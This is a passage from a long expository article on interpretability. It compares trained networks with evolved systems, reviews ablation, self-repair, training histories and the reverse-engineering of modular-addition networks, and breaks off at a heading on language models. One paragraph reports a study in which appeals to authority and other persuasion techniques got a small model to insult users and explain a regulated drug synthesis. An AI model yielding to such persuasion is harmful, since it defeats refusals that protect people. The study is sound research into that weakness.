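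The designs are also less tied to one piece of hardware than Thompson's circuit, which didn't transfer reliably even to another chip of the same model. In a talk announced by IEEE SSCS, a professional society for circuit engineers, Sengupta planned to present AI design methods that transfer from one manufacturing process to another.

### Control before mechanism

The table applies the six kinds of understanding to the three cases.

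| Kind | Evolved circuit | Minimal cell | Radio chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Good for new patterns of pulses, poor for a new chip | Good for the loss of many metabolic genes | Available only by running the trained network or a simulation |
| Control | More evolution adapts it to new conditions | Biologists add or remove genes and test the result | Engineers specify a behavior and get a shape |
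| Mechanism of one behavior | Known, except for how the pulse's length leaves a trace | Known for much of the metabolism, but not for separating chromosomes | The physics is known, but not what each part of a shape contributes |
| Mechanism of the whole | No, since the rebuilt version failed | No, since about 65 proteins are unexplained | No |
| Origin | The run can be traced back to the first ancestor that responded to the tones | The team knows why it kept each gene, but less about how the gene evolved | Engineers know the goal and the search method |
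| Assurance | A partial argument against sudden failure | Little beyond the conditions tested | Mostly from measuring finished chips |

In all three cases, people could get the behavior they wanted before they could explain it, and explaining it took much more skilled work than producing it. Thompson's circuit evolved while he worked on something else, but he and Layzell needed a collection of methods to understand most of it. Biologists finished the minimal cell in 2016 and were still working out what its genes do ten years later. People could also predict behavior before they understood its mechanism, though less consistently. For example, the simulated cell divides on time even though its programmers had to invent the force that separates its chromosomes.

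A complete list of parts helped less with Thompson's evolved circuit than with the 6502. Thompson could read every bit of the circuit's configuration, but the configuration didn't include the physical effects that the circuit used to measure time. Trained networks largely avoid this problem, because a copy of the weights gives almost exactly the same output on another machine.

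## What do the methods of biology find in a trained network?

Biologists have always studied things that nobody designed. They remove a part and see what changes, watch it form in an embryo, look for it in other species, or leave the animal whole and run experiments on its behavior. Researchers have tried all of these methods on trained networks, and Anthropic called its 2025 study of a language model a "biology". Researchers also talk about networks the way biologists talk about organs, saying that one neuron is for detecting curves or that another's job is to recognize French. Philosophers disagree about what such statements mean, and so about what evidence would support them.

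### What a part is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound, but only the pumping is its function. *Function and Teleology* describes the etiological view, which holds that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Cars have windshield wipers because wipers clear water, and animals have hearts because hearts that pumped blood kept their ancestors alive. For living things, this view is also called the selected-effects account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that the selection can be natural selection or a similar process.

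Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denied that naming a part's function generally explains why the part is there. He imagined a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic and happened to work as a sundial. Local people have used it to tell the time for centuries, so casting a shadow is its function, but that doesn't explain how the stone got there. Cummins thought functions in science explain what a larger system can do. Pumping is the heart's function because it helps explain how blood circulates. On this causal-role account, a part's function doesn't depend on its history, but it does depend on which ability someone wants to explain. For example, the heart's throbbing also has a function if someone wants to explain how doctors diagnose heart disease with a stethoscope.

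The selected-effects account applies to a trained network only if training is a kind of selection. Gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than choosing among many variants, so it isn't obviously selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts it as selection, and answers the objection that the gradient steers the changes, so they aren't random, by replying that breeders steer variation too. But breeders only choose the parents, and can't calculate which change to each gene would help. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the variation in the random starting weights, from which training strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. On that view, selection acts on only one batch of variants, since training never generates another.

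A third approach doesn't require variants. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that an outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of the same kind helped to create or reinforce the behavior that produces it. Training fits this description well, since it reinforces whatever lowered the loss. That seems enough for the selected-effects account, as long as people remember that training selects only for low loss.

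Even when selection shapes a whole system, it may not have favored every part. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued this in 1979 with an example from St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Its domes rest on round arches, with tapering triangular spaces called spandrels between neighboring arches. Any dome set on round arches creates spandrels, but the mosaics in these fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin accused other biologists of inventing a purpose for every trait without checking whether it was a by-product.

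Some neurons in image classifiers may be by-products too, even though they respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats, and so seem necessary for recognizing it. Ablating such a neuron can't settle whether the network needs it, because ablation tests only a network "whose training process assumed the presence of that neuron", as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. The study therefore added a term to the training to control how selective the neurons became. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that networks do better when researchers prevent these highly selective neurons from forming.

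A cat neuron can therefore have a causal role in a finished network even if the network would have worked better without it. To show a causal role, researchers have to intervene on the finished network and find what the part contributes. To show a selected effect, they also need evidence that training strengthened the part because of that contribution, which requires copies of the network saved earlier in training or a new training run.

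### Removing a part

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. It computes the scores from a running total, to which each layer adds its output. Layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and blocks of neurons. Because the contributions add up, researchers can calculate how much one head adds to the right word's score, called the head's direct effect. They can also ablate the head, by setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated text, and see how far the score falls.

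Ablating a head often lowers the right word's score by less than the head directly adds to it, even though later parts of the model also lose information they relied on. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this self-repair. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3.

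In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer often contributed more, and some late blocks of neurons that normally lower the top word's score lowered it less. These effects restored about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The researchers named this compensation after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off, but no part of the model grows back, since its weights stay fixed throughout the experiment. The later parts behave differently only because their input has changed.

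Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but the amount varied so much from word to word that they doubted it had a single explanation. They traced possibly 30% of it to a step that many researchers had treated as a technicality. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Let S be that size before the ablation and S′ the size afterward. In the simplest case, where no other part reacts, the right word's score changes by

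(S/S′ − 1) × the old score + (S/S′) × the change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the old score is 15, the head added 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the total so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. It falls by less than 0.5 because dividing by a smaller number magnifies everything that remains.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair was there before the ablation. They asked models from four families whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting the signal from these core neurons, the team turned it down in steps. They called its strength λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the core signals the opposite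 answer. The contribution of a later part to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If a part's own contribution is 1 and its γ is −3, it contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, which works against the right answer. With the core's signal gone, it contributes 1. The contribution rises because the part always counteracts the core in proportion to the core's signal, and the ablation removed that signal. Someone who compared only these two cases would wrongly think that the part had started to compensate for the loss of the core.

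Of the 81 later parts Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted the parts' contributions at two strengths the team had not used for fitting, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. This is good evidence against a switch that turns on when the core fails. But it comes from one task with one-word answers, and the team chose parts whose weights linked them to words about truth. The team attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation to the division step, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the causes of compensation may differ between tasks.

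A researcher who ablates a part and sees little change can't conclude that the part does little. Similarly, Cummins pointed out that a person who loses the left kidney can still clear waste from the blood, even though clearing waste was that kidney's function. Researchers can instead ablate several parts together, as Thompson did when he froze groups of cells in his evolved circuit, or vary a signal's strength, as Ahmad and colleagues did.

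Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Saphra describes a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French. The neuron may have no specific role in French, and removing it may disturb many other parts that the model needs for French.

### Watching a part form

Backups in a model are puzzling because nobody ablates its parts in normal use. An earlier study had suggested that they come from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout. They conjectured that gradient descent sometimes breaks parts by accident, so backups are useful during training even if not afterward.

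This idea comes from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four questions about any animal behavior: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it is good for, and how it evolved. In a network, training takes the place of both development and evolution. Researchers can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training, whereas biologists have to reconstruct most of evolution from fossils and living species.

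The best-known example of a part that researchers watched form is the induction head, which helps a model repeat a pattern from earlier in a text. If a story has mentioned Marie Zelnik and the name "Marie" comes up again, the head raises the score of "Zelnik" as the next word. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each word with the word before it. The induction head finds the word marked "Marie", which is "Zelnik", and copies it. An ordinary model therefore needs at least two layers to do this.

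In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked induction heads through the training of more than 30 models. The heads formed within a short period early in training, and at the same time the models abruptly became better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Models with a single layer had no such jump. When the team altered the architecture so that one layer was enough to form the heads, the jump appeared in those models too. This is much stronger evidence than timing alone that the heads cause the improvement, although for the larger models the team had mostly correlations.

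Saphra thinks researchers should routinely study how a network develops during training. In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient, she criticizes explanations that consider only the finished network. For centuries, she writes, Europeans saw a bird that fed a cuckoo's chick as a generous host, but people who know how cuckoos evolved can see that the bird has been tricked. A structure in a network might similarly be left over from early training, as the human tailbone is from ancestors with tails, or it might be a side effect that was never useful.

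She nearly made this mistake herself. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds and found that they formed distinct clusters that handled unfamiliar examples differently. Training might have trapped the classifiers in different solutions, or one cluster might have contained classifiers that were learning more slowly and would eventually join the other. Only checkpoints saved during training could distinguish these explanations. They showed that classifiers near the center of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, while some others moved to the better cluster.

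Saphra doesn't claim that history answers every question. Some organs have an obvious purpose, and she agrees that causal claims need interventions as well as observations of training. Studying a model's history is also hard in practice, because companies rarely share checkpoints and researchers almost never get to compare several training runs of a large model.

### Comparing separately trained networks

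Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently, which suggests that a lens in front of a light-sensitive surface is a good way to see. If separately trained networks also converge on the same parts, an explanation of one network will help explain others. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists such convergence among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability.

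Image networks provide some of the best evidence for convergence. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that his team had found curve detectors in every vision model they had examined. Ahmad and colleagues' results also suggest some convergence, because in all four of their language models one or two neurons accounted for about half of the effect on true-or-false answers. But the neurons were in different layers, and similar training data and architecture could explain the resemblance even if the arrangement is not especially good.

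Individual neurons in language models match much less often. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons consistently responded to the same text as a neuron in the other copies. Superposition may explain part of this, because two networks could learn the same features but spread them over their neurons in different ways. The differences between Saphra's classifiers are harder to explain this way, because the classifiers handled new examples differently. So researchers have reason to expect common features such as curves in a new network, but they can't assume that it will have the same neurons or generalize in the same way.

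Differences between versions of a model can also be useful. Saphra's group trained many versions from different random starts and looked for internal structures that went along with particular behavior across all of them. A link that holds across many versions is better evidence than anything they could learn from a single finished model.

### Experiments on behavior

Researchers can also study what a network does without examining its internals. In "Machine behaviour" (*Nature*, 2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed that scientists study AI systems as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings and experimenting on it. They adapted Tinbergen's four questions to machines and recommended studying single systems, groups of systems, and groups of machines and people.

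"Call Me A Jerk," a 2025 study, used a standard design from psychology. Lennart Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user or explain how to synthesize a regulated drug, both of which it usually resisted. In half of the 28,000 conversations, the request used a technique known to persuade people, such as an appeal to authority. The other half used a matched request without the technique. The model complied with 72% of the persuasive requests and 33% of the others. It explained the synthesis 95% of the time when the user cited a famous AI researcher, compared with 5% when the user cited someone who knew nothing about AI.

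Experimenters can control such a test better than most tests on people or animals, because every conversation starts from an identical copy of the model with no memory of the last one. The results help people predict and change the model's behavior, but they don't explain why the techniques work. They may work because the model learned from the many written conversations in which people give in to an expert, or because it was later trained to be helpful. Results from a single small model are also weak evidence about newer ones.

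He and his colleagues think interpretability researchers have neglected this kind of work. To explain how a model deceives people, for example, they would first want to know what counts as deception, when the model does it, and what the deception achieves. Without knowing these things, a researcher could trace a circuit in great detail and still misunderstand what it is for.

### Advantages over neuroscience

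Neuroscientists have no exact copies of a brain, and they can't read or change every part of it as researchers can with a network. Olah listed these advantages and several others in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021):

- Researchers can record responses to millions of inputs without noise, and go back to the same neurons later.
- Many image networks reuse the same weights across the picture, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah counted about 1,000 in the early layers of one network, compared with roughly 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.
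- Researchers can start with random noise and adjust it until it strongly activates a neuron. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron probably detects more than an ear.
- Different laboratories can study exactly the same network and build on each other's work.

He added that researchers don't have to harm animals, though he thought it worth asking whether networks might one day deserve moral concern.

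Knowing a network's connections helps less than it might seem, as biologists' experience shows. A complete map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, was not enough to explain the worm's behavior, as He and colleagues note. The map didn't include the strengths of the connections. Researchers who study trained networks have those strengths, but they still have to work out what the neurons represent, and large language models have millions of neurons.

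### Where networks and organisms differ

Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, doubts the comparison with machines that many neuroscientists use to explain the brain. People can write programs in Python without thinking about transistors, because engineers designed computers to keep the two levels apart. Using Marr's levels of explanation assumes a similar separation in the brain, but nobody designed the brain to have it. Chirimuuta cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that the signals cells use to maintain themselves may also matter to thinking. Evolution also reuses parts for new purposes, so a part may have several jobs or no obvious one.

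In reply to similar doubts, the roboticist Joshua Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin argued that modern machines, including deep neural networks, are less rigid and modular than older ones. Chirimuuta answers that this makes them less useful for explaining the brain. Comparisons with machines helped because people understood the machines, and they understand trained networks much less well. She adds that this ignorance could also hide differences between networks and organisms.

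Her doubts are about using machines to understand organisms, and only some of them apply in the other direction. A network's calculations are not mixed up with a metabolism. The chip needs power and cooling, but researchers can ignore both and study the weights, which makes a network easier to study than a brain in this respect. But training, like evolution, can reuse a part for a new purpose. Her warning about hidden differences also applies. The term "self-repair" suggests a body responding to an injury, which may have distracted researchers from counterweights that were active all along.

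Other critics object that a network has no body and no environment in which it has to survive. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that explanations in terms of selected functions became credible through their use on organisms, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, so on this argument any connection between their internal states and the world comes from the people who rate their answers.

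Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take the opposite view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), arguing that training can give a model's internal states functions and real meaning. They don't think giving the model a body would settle whether its states have meaning. A body would let it link the word "coconut" to the sight and feel of one, but someone would still have to explain what connects those sensations to actual coconuts.

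This dispute matters most for claims about selected functions. If Cojocariu is right, a feature that responds to coconuts may have the function of predicting what people write about coconuts but no function concerning the fruit itself. The dispute hardly affects ablation or experiments on behavior, which need only a system with parts or responses to test. It also doesn't affect Cummins's account, which applies to anything, alive or not, that has abilities we want to explain.

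## How completely can a small trained network be reverse-engineered?

An ablation or a training history usually reveals something about one part of a network. Some researchers have tried to explain every part of networks small enough to make that realistic. The best-known example is the network that learned clock arithmetic by turning addition into rotation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that they had fully reverse-engineered it. Other researchers have since filled in a missing step and disputed part of the account.

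### Adding on a circle

The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but it has only one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest.

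At first the network memorized the training pairs and did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking."

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network works like this:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle a × k × 360°/113. The network stores the angle as a point on a circle, using its cosine and sine.
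2. The attention heads and neurons combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b. The cosine, for instance, follows the school identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is k × 360°/113. This has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

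This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 50 lies at 70° and 80 lies at 328°. The two angles add up to 398°, which is the same direction as 38°, where 17 lies. But 25 lies only about 3° away, so this frequency alone hardly separates 17 from 25. The table shows how the other frequencies help, assuming that all five count equally.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
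|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Of all the wrong answers, 33 and 1 come closest, with 2.6 each. Only 17 scores a full 1 at every frequency.

### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues supported their account with four kinds of evidence:

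- **Repeating patterns.** The stored points, the attention, the neurons' activations and the final scores all rise and fall regularly as the input numbers increase. A memorized table of answers would have no reason to look like this. But the patterns alone don't show how the network uses them.
- **Output weights.** The weights that lead from the neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. What they read from the neurons closely matches the cosine and sine of w(a + b). This rules out a network that places numbers on circles but never adds the angles.
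- **Single neurons.** For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with only one frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activation. The pattern is therefore present in most individual neurons and doesn't appear only when researchers average over many of them.
- **Ablations.** Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. So the frequencies aren't by-products like the spandrels of St Mark's, and the network doesn't depend on some other method working alongside them.

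The team also measured, at each stage of training, how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers. Over the next 8,000, the circuit for adding angles grew steadily, although accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. Then the network lost its memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The team attributed this to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favors methods that work with small ones. The networks they trained without weight decay or a similar pressure never made the jump.

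### Clock or pizza?

Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons carry out the second step. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that very similar networks can do this step in different ways. They trained networks to add modulo 59, and in some they fixed the attention heads so that both numbers always got equal weight. These networks seemed to average the two points instead of adding their angles. They called this method the "pizza" and the original one the "clock."

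An ordinary clock face shows how averaging can work. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 in clock arithmetic. The midpoint of each pair lies on the straight line that runs from 2 to 8 through the center. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 11 and 5, which also add up to 4, because their midpoint is the center of the clock, where all the lines cross.

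Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in their networks. When they restricted a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, with the errors concentrated on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle. With three circles, which fail on different pairs, it reached 91%. On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Small changes in the architecture could switch networks from one method to the other, and some networks used neither.

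In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked out what the neurons do in pizza-type networks. Each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate the whole area, which a known formula links to the right score. The team also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in their main network's final scores, while the pizza formula explained 86%. Weaker signals at twice the main frequencies compensated for inputs that the pizza method handles poorly.

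McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the two methods are really one. They compared both with the Chinese remainder theorem, which says when a few remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The network's frequencies act like rough remainders. In the sum above, frequency 14 narrows the answer to a group that includes 9, 17 and 25, and frequency 35 then excludes 9 and 25.

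In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined all the neurons that share a frequency as a group. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what adding the two points would produce. They concluded that the clock, as first described, doesn't arise naturally. But the older description remains in use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), for example, calls the network well understood and says it uses the clock algorithm.

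These accounts all include the circles and the handful of frequencies, but they differ about the second step. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" also depends partly on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. On that view, Zhong and colleagues found a real difference in how networks implement the same general algorithm.

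Researchers can also miss the structure altogether if they use the wrong mathematics. An earlier study of networks that multiply modulo a prime found every frequency in use and no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) writes each number as a power of one fixed number and relabels it by its exponent. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers now means adding their labels, so researchers can look for a clock again.

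### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed a stricter test. If researchers really understand a network, they should be able to prove its accuracy with less work than testing it on every input would take.

The worked sum shows how this could be possible. The right answer scores 5 − 2.6 = 2.4 higher than the next-highest answers. The formula depends only on a + b − c, so this gap is the same for every pair of numbers. Suppose someone could prove from the weights that no score in the real network differs from the formula's by more than 1. The gap could then shrink by at most 2, so the network would have to be right on all 12,769 pairs, without anyone needing to test them.

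A compact proof is judged by how much computing it takes to check and how close its guarantee comes to the network's true accuracy. Trying every input gives a perfect guarantee but takes the most computing, while a proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes none and is useless. A good explanation of the network should make possible a proof that takes little computing to check and still gives a high guarantee. Gaps in the explanation weaken the guarantee, because the proof must allow for any unexplained part doing as much harm as it can.

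Gross and colleagues tried this on an easier task than addition. Their networks take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head and no neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. The 151 networks they trained averaged 99.9% accuracy.

Trying all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Because the head blends the numbers it reads, if the right answer scores highest when the smaller numbers are copies of one another, it also scores highest for mixtures of them. A proof using this shortcut took about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95% accuracy on average. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation took around 2 million operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70%.

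The guarantees fell because small errors add up. The team could describe each of several weight matrices as a simple pattern plus a little noise. In the real network the noise mostly stays small, but they had no short argument for why. A proof can avoid the problem by multiplying the full matrices together, but that takes more computing. A proof that saves computing by simplifying each matrix separately has to assume that the errors reinforce one another at every step. Gross and colleagues consider this a major obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

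Yip and colleagues had a similar problem with the rectangles. They proved, without trying every input, that the rectangles miss the true area by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, but the actual error was only 3% to 5%. They knew that an oversized rectangle often sits next to an undersized one, but they couldn't find a way to prove, with little computation, how much of the error cancels.

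### Two explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs had a more practical use in a dispute about a harder kind of arithmetic, in which a network learns to take two reorderings of five objects and give the combined result. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a collection like this a group, and the numbers from 0 to 112, added modulo 113, form a simpler one.

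In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the account of modular addition to such networks. They proposed that the network turns its two inputs into matrices (small tables of numbers that can represent rotations or reorderings), multiplies them, and finds the answer whose matrix best fits the product.

In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. They argued that the network sorts the reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place. A neuron stays near zero when the right answer belongs to its class, and otherwise raises the scores of all the answers outside that class. When the contributions of many neurons are added up, the right answer has the highest score.

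Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. Both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had explained exactly how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices shuffle a small set of points in space. For reorderings of four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of points. The neurons' combined output depends only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one.

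This also explained why networks learned one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common type needs only five points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then tried to turn the explanations into proofs about 100 networks trained on five objects. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half. On inspection, many of these didn't fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points.

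A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because researchers have to decide how to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and a different translation might give a higher guarantee. But a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the account couldn't describe, the results still seemed to support it.

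For all these proofs, people had to work out an argument by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this by deriving a proof from any crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the first one's activations, across many layers, using a limited number of features at a time. When tested on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single blocks of neurons, but the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model.

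### How complete the understanding is

Researchers have come close to understanding the whole mechanism of networks trained on modular addition. Such a network has only one task, so explaining how it does that task explains nearly everything in it. Someone with only the formulas could build a working adder, though it wouldn't reproduce the neurons that the formulas fit poorly. Researchers can also predict results they haven't tested, such as which sums a pizza network with one circle will get wrong. They have shown less ability to control these networks, since most of their interventions removed or simplified parts to test the explanation rather than to give a network a new behavior.

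Researchers know in outline how the network forms. Nanda and colleagues identified the stages of training but couldn't predict when the jump would come. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and found the frequencies spread roughly evenly over all possible values, so the choice of frequencies looks like an accident of the random start. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) described the training process as much less well explained than the finished algorithms, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) is still developing a theory of it for a simplified network. McCracken and colleagues don't know why some architectures learn every frequency while others learn only a few.

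A computer can easily check this network completely by trying all 12,769 input pairs. Compact proofs matter for networks with too many possible inputs to try, but they have achieved little there so far.

Several things made this network unusually easy to study. Researchers knew exactly what it was supposed to compute, so they could check every guess against the right answer. Mathematicians had already worked out the theory of circles, frequencies and groups. The network also had few distinct parts, since five frequencies account for most of what its more than 200,000 weights do.

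Even a small network can be hard to reverse-engineer. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on other simple tasks. The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. Their standard for full understanding is demanding, but the result suggests that whether a short formula describes a network's weights matters more than how many weights it has.

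Some language models contain similarly neat mechanisms. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights uses the same circuit to add ordinary numbers, count forward through the months and work out days of the week. But addition is a tiny part of what that model does, and most of its other tasks have no exact mathematical description for researchers to start from.

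## How far has reverse-engineering got with large language models?

The researchers who reverse-engineered the clock-arithmetic network knew its one task in advance, and it had only 512 neurons. A large language model has millions of neurons and does thousands of different things. Until recently, hardly any of those neurons seemed to make sense. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater had no guess about what it did. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

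### Undoing superposition

Most researchers blamed superposition, the sharing of neurons between features. Suppose a network has four neurons and has to represent six unrelated features. It can manage this if each feature activates a different pair of neurons:

| Feature | Neurons it activates |
|---|---|
| Cats | 1 and 2 |
| Tax law | 1 and 3 |
| Korean | 1 and 4 |
| Football | 2 and 3 |
| Rhyme | 2 and 4 |
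| Error messages | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 responds to cats, tax law and Korean, so its activity alone doesn't show which of them is present. The pair of active neurons identifies the feature, as long as only one feature is present. But an error message about cats and a rhyme about tax law both activate all four neurons, so the activations can't distinguish the two texts. Superposition is therefore useful only if most features are absent from most texts.

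Researchers try to undo it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activations as a sum of a few features. Let x be the list of activations at one place in the model. The autoencoder has m candidate features, usually many more than there are neurons, and makes two calculations:

- It gives each feature a strength, fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ), which should be zero for most features.
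- It rebuilds the activations from those strengths, x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each dᵢ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts e, c, d and b to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a huge number of recorded activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The sum in brackets penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

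In the four-neuron example, a text about cats gives the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder could describe them with a single "cats" direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), at strength 1.41. It could also use one direction for neuron 1 and another for neuron 2, each at strength 1. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is 1.41λ for the cats direction and 2λ for the separate neurons, so training favors the cats direction. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the penalty doesn't favor cats plus error messages over tax law plus rhyme, because it is exactly the same for both.

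This objective doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature if those texts have something in common. The rebuilt activations are also never quite right, and what the features leave out evidently affects the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of substituting rebuilt activations for the real ones at one layer. Even with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

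### How one model adds 36 and 59

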